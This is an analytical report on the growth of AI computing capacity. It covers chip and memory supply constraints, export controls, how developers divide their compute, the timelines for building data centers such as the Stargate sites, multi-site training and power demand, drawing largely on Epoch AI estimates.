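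Epoch AI also sees hints that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the timing of new products could explain the apparent slowdown. The amount of compute sold grows as factories make more chips and as each chip becomes more powerful. Chip performance rises in jumps, when new generations go on sale. Blackwell went from about a third of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2025 to nearly 70% of its computing revenue in the following quarter. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales when its quarter ended in July 2026. Until it records those sales, growth has to come mostly from selling more of the existing chips.

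Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined compute doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer TPUs are also faster. Google's suppliers tend to switch quickly from one TPU model to the next, with little overlap, so a single quarter is weak evidence of the trend. The extra TPUs also need parts from the same factories that supply Nvidia, so some of Google's gain may mean fewer chips for other buyers.

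### From wafer to server

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designed them. It prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, the processor leaves the wafer stage roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and is packaged about eight weeks before. Nvidia or an outside firm such as Dell builds the chips into servers, and many Blackwell chips go into racks of 72. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

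In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of the most advanced wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limited the supply of AI chips, while wafers were available to anyone who could outbid the makers of phones and laptops. Packaging has proved fairly quick to expand, with TSMC's capacity growing from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 two years later.

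Memory was probably the scarcest part in late 2026. SK Hynix told investors in October that it had sold out through 2029 (Schoon 2026, *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*). It expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and in July its chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Samsung has sold its 2027 supply of high-bandwidth memory, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory (Faisal 2026, *AI Ate the Memory Market*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

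These statements come from sellers describing their own market to investors, and a company can sell out while its output grows quickly. But customers don't normally commit to buying something for years if they expect it to be easy to get. Memory makers also have a reason to build cautiously. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity among the risks that could follow the shortage. If SK Hynix is right, supply will need at least three years to catch up with demand.

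Wafers have become scarce too. TSMC told investors on 15 October that demand exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. Park (박, 2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that the company reached this view after checking its customers' finances, data center construction and power supply, and had sent staff to the United States to look. Manufacturing equipment is also in short supply. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year, although most of the new capacity will now go to advanced chips.

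New factories take longer to build than new packaging lines. TSMC has announced another plant in Tainan for its 3-nanometer process, which is used to make many new AI chips, and expects production in the first half of 2028. The building for its second Arizona plant is finished, and the plant is due to start in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's (张) report on the October earnings call. Output from the newer 2-nanometer process should double in 2027. Even so, TSMC's chairman could not tell investors whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders (Zheng 郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*).

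*Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, a 2026 blog post that its author wrote in two hours, splits the growth of compute into three parts. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.4 a year, new factories 1.2, and taking wafers away from phones and other devices 1.8. Multiplied together, they give threefold growth. The factor of 1.8 can't last. AI's share of 3-nanometer wafers is due to rise from 60% to 86% by the end of 2027, and from 60% no share can grow by more than two thirds. (The 60% isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12% for 2025, which covers 5-nanometer wafers as well.)

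Without that factor, sales of compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months. The stock of chips and the leading developers' compute would eventually slow to the same rate. If the time horizon then kept doubling with each doubling of compute, as it has historically, it would also double every 16 months. In 2026, time horizons grew faster relative to compute, doubling every 3.6 months while compute grew roughly fourfold a year. At that ratio, the time horizon would double every nine or ten months.

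The three factors are quick estimates. AI companies could take more wafers on the 2-nanometer process as it expands, but TSMC's revenue suggests that there isn't much left to take. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. Moving all the capacity now used for phones to high-performance computing would enlarge that business by less than a third. The post acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have a poor record, citing the biologist Paul Ehrlich's lost bet that a basket of metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. But it argues that chip factories respond to high prices much more slowly than mines do, and the construction dates support this for at least the next two years.

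### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips to comply with the rules, including the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's computing power. The US government blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025, then partly loosened the rules later that year. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

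While parts are scarce, export controls that stop Nvidia from selling a chip in China mostly free wafers and memory for chips it can sell elsewhere. The controls therefore affect who gets compute more than how much the world produces. US policy now requires a seller to show, before exporting the H200 (an upgraded H100) to China, that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The controls have probably helped the measured trend slightly, because American companies built the systems that set the time-horizon records.

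Export controls have limited the chip supply more in China, because they also cover manufacturing equipment and memory. Epoch AI's data are consistent with reports that Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in late 2024, before new restrictions. Huawei produced about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, roughly 4% of the world's additions. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

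### How developers divide their share

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20%. Epoch AI estimates that these two companies, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta had less than half in total. Recommendation systems for posts and advertisements, smaller developers, and image and video generators use much of the rest.

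That leaves the leading AI companies room to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year instead, they reach 80% in three years. The leading companies are still moving toward a larger share. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although some of the extra money goes to higher rental prices rather than more compute.

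A developer can make a similar shift by moving its own compute from other uses to training. About a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute went to inference. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the training runs behind released models took only about 7%. If OpenAI's total compute tripled every year and it doubled that 7% share each time, the compute for those runs would grow sixfold a year. Three doublings would bring the share to nearly 60%, leaving little for experiments and users. Training runs could therefore grow very fast for a few years even if total compute grew much more slowly, but some of the added compute would have to come from experiments.

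Research compute grows more slowly, by contrast, when serving customers takes a rising share of the total. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* guesses that inference now takes about half of OpenAI's compute, if not more. If inference's share rose from a quarter to a half over two years while total compute grew ninefold, the research share would fall from 75% to 50%, and research compute would grow only sixfold, or about 2.4-fold a year instead of threefold. The post argues that developers dislike this because they earn money from today's models in order to train better ones. But revenue from users pays for the chips, so a developer can't limit inference for long without slowing its chip purchases.

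### Demand from users

Epoch AI measures users' demand in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce if all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of total compute at the end of 2025.

The calculation follows the two stages of answering a request. A model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, at a rate limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. It then writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (its internal numbers) and stored data about the conversation so far, so memory speed is usually the limit. When the chips serve hundreds of users at once, each fetch of the weights can be shared among them, but every conversation still needs its own data. Epoch AI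 adjusted the theory to fit 111 measured runs, which cut the estimated output of a typical rack by more than a third. The chips could write 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens, as in long coding sessions.

Capacity measured this way was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across the industry, was growing about tenfold a year. The chips could still have handled all the world's traffic with short prompts, but the margin was much smaller with long ones. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta reportedly do, those engineers alone would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

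Tenfold growth in tokens probably overstates the growth in demand for chips. A token from a small, cheap model counts the same as one from a large model, and because prices have fallen, some of the growth may come from tasks that people would not pay much for. Chip rental prices are better evidence of a shortage, because they reflect what customers will pay for the chips themselves. An index of these prices had risen by 48% when The Decoder reported on it in April 2026, and Bank of America's analysts expected demand to exceed supply through at least 2029. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that half of the rental companies the firm asked had no H100s or H200s left, although both chips were by then at least a generation old. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell chips, or about $11 per chip per hour, roughly twice the open-market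 price.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a measure of inference capacity that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. For the long requests typical of AI agents, capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Newer chips have improved more in memory and memory speed than in arithmetic, and generating tokens depends most on memory. Growth in H100-equivalents therefore understates growth in the work that chips can do for agents. The extra inference capacity probably also helps research, because training a model on problems with checkable answers involves generating huge numbers of attempts. This may explain a little of why growth in time horizons has sped up while growth in chip sales has not, though a 4.6-fold increase is still well short of tenfold.

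### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, a run in 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros), about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI considered four physical limits, but not whether anyone would pay for such a run.

| Limit | What the study expected by 2030 | Largest possible run |
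|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Communication delays | Today's ways of connecting chips | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The study judged that a training run of 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. The largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5e26 FLOP, so a 2e29 run would need 400 times as much compute. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has measured since 2020, a developer would reach 2e29 FLOP in early 2029. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales are growing, that would take until about the start of 2032.

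Power at single sites has grown faster than the study projected. A training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 6 GW, and the study projected that one campus might reach 2 to 5 GW by 2030. By early 2026, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had about 1.1 GW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. At that pace, one site would reach 6 GW in early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, faster than power, because newer chips do more computation with the same power.

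The forecast for chips also holds up so far. The study matched 100 million H100-equivalents to a run of 9e29 FLOP, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would take about 22 million, more than the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they would finish the run in a little over four months. If OpenAI used a third of its chips for the run, it would need about 66 million H100-equivalents in total, nearly 40 times what it had at the end of 2025. It would have them in the second half of 2028 if its compute grew fourfold a year, or at the end of 2029 if it grew 2.5-fold. If growth dropped to 1.7-fold, as it might once no more wafers can be shifted to AI from other industries, OpenAI would have them around the end of 2032.

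The study may have ranked the two tightest limits, power and chip production, in the wrong order. TSMC's estimate of demand already accounts for customers' access to power, and it still exceeds what TSMC's factories can make. TSMC benefits from saying that demand exceeds supply, but it is also spending $60 to $64 billion in 2026 partly because of that estimate.

Less evidence is available about the limits from data and communication delays, because no known training run has come near either. Grok 4's training run was about 120 times smaller than the low estimate of the data limit. By the study's count, the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and images, video and audio might triple the usable total. Text written by AI could add much more, but the study included this only as speculation. Since then, developers have relied heavily on problems with checkable answers, which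 models can practice on without new human text, so the low estimate looks pessimistic, at least for mathematics and programming.

Even the low estimate of the limit from delays is 15 times the target. In every training step, signals have to pass through all the layers of the model and back, which takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips are available. Developers can put more text into each step, but past a certain amount the extra text teaches the model less, so larger models need more steps in a row. Training on practice problems makes the limit harder to predict, because the model has to write out each attempt one token at a time before it can learn from the result, and the study's calculation for ordinary text does not include that delay.

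## How long it takes to build the data centers

Developers can't use a chip until it is installed in a building with power and cooling. At OpenAI's largest data center, in Abilene, Texas, builders took about 16 months to get from bare land to a first working building, and another 13 months to get all eight working. If every project took that long regardless of size, compute would arrive later but grow just as fast. Construction slows the growth rate only if bigger projects take longer or more projects run late than before.

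### From empty land to running chips

Lancium leases out the Abilene site, Crusoe put up the buildings and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the computers for OpenAI, according to the data center directory Baxtel. Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, supplies them with 103 megawatts (MW), and costs about $3.9 billion including the chips.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates each stage from satellite images, permits and company statements. Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. Thirteen months later, the first building had its chillers and Oracle was delivering the first racks of chips. That building was running by late September 2025 and the second by December. Two more followed in May 2026 and another two by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started around the beginning of November. Because the buildings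 opened in phases, OpenAI had 127,000 H100-equivalents more than a year before it had the full one million.

The 29 months exclude much of the early work. Trade guides such as Bizety's *AI Factory* (2025) and one by the recruitment firm LVI Associates (2025) give rough durations for a project that starts from nothing. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* reports average mid-2025 waiting times for electrical equipment.

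| Step | Typical duration | What can happen at the same time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study, with checks on local power | 2 to 6 months | Talks with utilities and equipment makers | Bizety, LVI Associates |
| Site purchase and permits | 6 to 9 months, but permits can take 18 | Design, power contract, equipment orders | Bizety |
| Delivery of large transformers | 128 weeks | Everything from permits to fit-out | Wood Mackenzie |
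| Delivery of switchgear | 44 weeks | Permits and construction | Wood Mackenzie |
| Land clearing, foundations and frame | About 9 months before roofing starts, at one Texas site | Work on neighboring buildings | Epoch AI |
| Cooling, wiring, racks and network | About 5 months after the roof is finished | Chip delivery, utility connection | Epoch AI |
| Utility connection on site | No extra time, or 1 to 3 months | Fit-out | LVI Associates |
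| Testing | 2 to 4 months | Fit-out of the next building | LVI Associates |

The steps in building a data center would take five to seven years if done one after another. Most large projects take 18 to 24 months, according to Opendock's *Data Center Construction Timeline*, because developers overlap the steps. Racks and other computing hardware arrive in months 10 to 18, while crews are still working on parts of the site.

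Transformers are the hardest item to fit into that schedule. A wait of 128 weeks is about two and a half years, longer than the whole project should take, so a developer has to order them long before construction or find a site that already has some. Abilene had a 200 MW substation from 2022 that could supply the first two buildings. Its 1 GW substation did not look complete until July 2026. The site also has its own gas turbines.

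Much of the work after the roof is on goes into installing the cooling system. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and fans can't remove that much heat. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the usual solution, in which pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid passes its heat to a water circuit, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air.

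Developers buy the chips last partly because they cost the most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. An empty building therefore wastes much less money than idle chips. Buying late also means that a delayed building can have better chips. Epoch AI expects the first building at Shackelford, a second OpenAI site 20 km from Abilene, to hold about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt when it opens in 2027, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. A delay leaves the developer with less compute in the meantime, but the site can end up with more.

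### Whether bigger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times, measured from planning a project to using the result, grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. They reasoned that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once because they don't know what AI will earn. Investors are more likely to fund one step, wait until the new compute has produced a model that earns revenue, and then decide on the next step. When each step takes longer to build, the decisions come further apart and compute grows more slowly.

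| What a developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory greatly expanded | $30 billion | 2 years |
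| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would exist around 2030. They estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

The slip is as long as five years because Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would give a delay of just 1.8 years. Suppose instead that each 2.2-fold increase is one round of investment, and that a round takes one year at the 2025 scale, two years after compute has grown tenfold, and three after it has grown a hundredfold. Reaching $1 trillion needs 5.3 rounds, which take 5.3 years if lead times stay the same and about ten years if they lengthen, close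 to the published dates. On this calculation, OpenAI's compute would double every ten and a half months at the start, but only every 21 months by the time it was worth $150 billion.

The result depends heavily on the one-year figure, which Edelman and Ho have doubts about. They write that lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase, in which case the calculation above gives a delay of less than two years. In their table, lead time grows by about eight months per tenfold increase from buying chips to expanding a chip factory. Much of the remaining growth comes from the last row, where building a new factory adds another two to three years. A developer waits that long only if nobody started the factory in advance, and TSMC is already building several.

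They also concede that investors may not need to wait for revenue if benchmarks become better at predicting it. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, governments could push projects through, and automation might speed up construction. Their most striking counterexample is Colossus 1, which xAI built in 122 days. It opened in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than one building at Abilene that took 16 months to build.

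xAI's next site supports the rule and also exposes a weakness in it. Epoch AI's records for Colossus 2 start in February 2025, and in June 2026 Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July. That is 16 months for eleven times the compute of Colossus 1, or a year more for one tenfold step. But by October 2025, less than eight months in, Colossus 2 was already running 280,000 H100-equivalents. Investors can learn from the first phase of a large site long before the last phase opens, so the time to finish the whole site overstates how long they have to wait.

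By late 2026 the slowdown that Edelman and Ho predicted had not appeared. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, and its spending commitments for 2026 implied roughly fourfold growth again, far above the 2.2-fold annual growth their forecast started from. Their figure is in dollars and so leaves out improvements in chips, but that explains only part of the difference. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, which they cited as a project taking four to five years, is now expected to be finished in 2028 instead of late 2029 or 2030. But one year is a short test of a ten-year forecast, and longer lead times would slow growth only gradually.

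The forecast probably missed mainly because developers did not wait to finish one round of construction before starting the next. Crews began clearing land at Shackelford in August 2025, before Abilene's first building was running. By early 2026, work had begun at all seven of OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States. Overlapping projects keeps compute growing, but it commits companies to the next round before they know how much the last one will earn. The lead-time argument therefore still applies if investors become more cautious.

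### Growth of the largest site

Since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI reported in September 2026. Chips have also become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Together these trends give the growth in compute at the largest site:

growth in power = 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year

growth in compute = 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2-fold a year

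doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.2 ≈ 7 months

Epoch AI's separate estimate for compute is 3.3-fold growth a year, also a doubling every seven months. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI calculates most sites' compute from their power and the efficiency of their chips. The compute estimate also rests on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites. When Epoch AI randomly varied the capacities and dates to reflect measurement error, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The middle figure is faster than the earlier trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading systems' performance had doubled every nine months since 2019, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year.

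In November 2026, the largest site by power was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW for computing equipment. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and Abilene 824 MW. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which estimates that about 80% of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Cooling and other overheads add roughly 20 to 40% to these figures. Colossus 2 has more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite using less power.

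Construction plans suggest that the power capacity of the largest data center will grow more slowly over the next year and a half. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the current record in about 18 months, equivalent to doubling every 16 months. Doubling every ten months would give about 3,600 MW by then. At the planned pace, and with chips improving by 40% a year, compute at the largest site would grow about 2.4-fold a year.

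Epoch AI's June projections for compute lead to a similar rate. They show no site far ahead of Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then two very large ones, a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Hyperion. Hyperion's projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028 would be about 30% below the fitted trend line's 5.3 million, although Epoch AI describes the projections as a return to the trend. Compute at the largest site would grow 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2's 1.1 million in July 2026, doubling every ten months. A new site could still break the record by the start of 2028 if someone builds it as fast as Colossus 2, but Epoch AI reviewed the candidates and thinks growth above the trend is unlikely through 2028.

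Construction also tends to fall behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling. New Carlisle was on time or close to it. Colossus 2 was forecast to reach 1 GW in February 2026, but in April it had only about half of the capacity expected for July. Abilene missed its July date by about four months. Epoch AI had expected Fairwater to be complete in September 2027, more than half a year before the currently expected date. Delays of four to nine months are large relative to a seven-month doubling time.

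### The Stargate sites

Stargate is a $500 billion data center project by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts the planned capacity of its seven US sites at over 9 GW, close to New York City's peak demand. The capacities in the table include power for cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | Latest known state | Expected completion |
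|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Spring 2024 | All eight buildings running, by estimate (November 2026) | Complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Summer 2025 | Roofing of the first of ten buildings (April 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Summer 2025 | Frame and roofing of the first building (March 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Autumn 2025 | Foundations (February 2026), then a dispute over gas supply | Late 2028, in doubt |
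| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Autumn 2025 | Official groundbreaking (June 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Early 2026 | Foundations (February 2026) | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Autumn 2025 | Some land cleared (February 2026) | Unknown |

About an eighth of the planned capacity is running. Most of the rest is due to be completed in the last quarter of 2028, so the sites will compete for the same equipment and workers. OpenAI has already changed its plans once, when it dropped an expansion of the Abilene site to 2.1 GW and moved the capacity to other sites. Microsoft took the adjoining 900 MW.

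Announced dates can also mean different things. Vantage, which is building Shackelford, promised the first building for late 2026. A state filing puts the end of construction in February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing, and projects that chips will be running in August 2027. The tenth building follows in November 2028.

If all seven sites open on time, they will hold about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million from all its suppliers then. Adding the new Stargate capacity to that stock gives 2.3-fold growth a year through 2028, or a doubling every ten months. If the unfinished sites open a year late, growth falls to 1.9-fold a year and the doubling time rises to 13 months. Stargate alone would not sustain the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025, though OpenAI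 also gets compute from other companies' data centers, which could raise both growth rates.

### Delays in 2026

In February the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could run late (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). About 5 GW was under construction, while up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. In July another firm, Currence, predicted delays for 30 to 50% of the year's large-scale capacity (Patrizio, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, 2026). Like Sightline, Currence counted about 5 GW under construction and 11 GW without visible progress. It is unlikely that neither figure changed in five months, so the July report probably isn't independent confirmation.

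Goldman Sachs predicted that only 50 to 60% of planned data center capacity would open within two years, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Suppose the plans would increase capacity 2.5-fold a year, making it 6.25 times as large after two years. If only 55% of the planned additions opened in that time, capacity would be 3.9 times as large, and it would double about every twelve months instead of every nine.

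That example assumes that the announced plans, if fully carried out, would only continue the trend, but developers probably announce more than that. More than a quarter of the projects due in 2025 were late too, yet the industry added a record amount of capacity that year. The measured growth of compute already includes those delays, so delays would slow it only if they got worse. Sightline's count of new capacity in 2025, nearly 6 GW, also looks incomplete. At Abilene's ratio of power to compute, the 13 million H100-equivalents sold that year would need about 15 GW. Many of those chips must have gone into sites that Sightline doesn't count or have still been waiting to be installed.

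The best-documented delay is at the Stargate site in New Mexico, called Project Jupiter, which needs gas to generate its own electricity. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state twice refused the route for the gas pipeline, whose completion has slipped to February 2027. SemiAnalysis thought the gas problem could delay the site by one or two years, according to ServerNews, a Russian trade publication. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, invoking a contract clause for events outside a company's control (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Oracle wanted to postpone its rent if the site opened late. Its contract still requires it to cover investors' costs for up to three years, according to the Financial Times, as cited by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn.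 By September the first phase was at least seven months behind, but Oracle says it is keeping to the original opening date.

Project Jupiter is nearly a quarter of Stargate's planned capacity, and other projects have had setbacks too. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, the Financial Times reported in October that at least 47 large US data center projects had been delayed or withdrawn, or had failed to win approval, during the year.

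Many of the delays come from waiting for electrical equipment. Analysts at PwC put the wait for high-capacity transformers at up to four years, according to pv magazine (2026). Between 2019 and 2025, demand rose by 274% for the transformers that connect generators to high-voltage lines and by 116% for substation transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of demand in 2025, Power Magazine reports, though waiting times shortened slightly that spring. Data centers compete for transformers with new power plants and with utilities replacing old equipment, so a developer that builds its own plant to avoid waiting for the grid may still have to wait for transformers.

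Skilled workers are scarce as well. In a Deloitte survey, 63% of respondents from the data center industry called the shortage of skilled labor their top challenge. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (Obando, 2026) reports that the Michigan site will employ about 700 union tradespeople. LVI Associates names hiring delays among the main reasons that schedules slip, but as a recruiter it has an interest in that conclusion. Experienced workers seem to be the scarcest, such as project managers and the engineers who test power and cooling systems before a building opens.

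Developers' inexperience adds to the problem. In a column excerpted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), Bloomberg's Chris Bryant writes that first-time developers are responsible for almost half of the US data center pipeline. He warns that AI companies could end up with more chips than their working data centers can hold. Chips were still in short supply in 2026, but if enough data centers are finished late, construction could limit compute more than chip production does. Chip sales would then overstate the growth of usable compute.

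### Training across several sites

A developer can partly get around the limit on any one site by training a model at several sites at once. In the simplest version, every site holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. At each step, every site calculates how the model's weights should change. The sites then exchange and average their results, and all apply the same update.

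Distance causes little delay, since a signal takes only about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York. The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a terabit-per-second link. Developers can pay for faster links, compress the updates or exchange them less often, but the last two may make each training step less effective. More connections also create more places where a run can fail.

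In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov worked out how a 10 GW training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The sites would average about 0.8 GW each, less than Abilene has now, and the 10 GW total exceeds the 6 GW needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP. They still expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Epoch AI reports that training across campuses remains uncommon and developers have demonstrated it only with models smaller than the leading ones.

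Until 2028, a single campus may be large enough for the largest training run. Extrapolating from Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run in late 2027 would take about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The Cedar Rapids campus should have 3.5 million by mid-November 2027, and Hyperion should have 3.7 million at the start of 2028. If both open several months late, the largest site available in the meantime would probably have about 2 million, and a developer that wanted to do the 2.5-million run would have to combine sites or train for longer. Neighboring campuses are the easiest to combine. By the end of 2028, Abilene and Shackelford together would have 4.6 million H100-equivalents and 2.2 GW of computing equipment, about as much power as Microsoft's Fairwater.

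Most of a developer's work doesn't need a single giant site. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and separate experiments can run wherever there are free chips. Practice attempts for a model to learn from can also be generated wherever there are free chips, because they are mostly text and easy to send. The size of the largest site therefore limits the biggest training run much more than it limits the search for better algorithms, which depends on the total compute at all sites. Training across sites doesn't increase that total, and every additional site needs its own permits, transformers and construction crew.

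## Whether there is enough electricity

At the end of 2025, running all the world's AI chips at full power would have taken about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI got this figure by multiplying the number of chips sold by the maximum power each one draws, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the data center. Actual use was lower, because chips don't all run at full power at once and many of those sold late in the year were not yet installed.

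According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI's total power demand was still in the tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. It has probably passed 50 GW since then. If sales of compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock of chips grew about 2.7-fold. Because chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, their power needs would have grown 1.9-fold, to around 57 GW. About 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, so the US share would be roughly 22 GW at the end of 2025 and 40 GW a year later.

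### Capacity and energy

The AI chips themselves draw only about 40% of a data center's power. Epoch AI worked this out for servers built around Nvidia's GB200 chips. For every watt the AI chips draw, the whole server draws 1.53 watts, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and network links. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply that by 1.14. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4 at peak, so for each watt that reaches an AI chip the site draws

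1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44 watts

Even a site with no cooling, lighting or losses at all could therefore run only 40% more chips on the same power.

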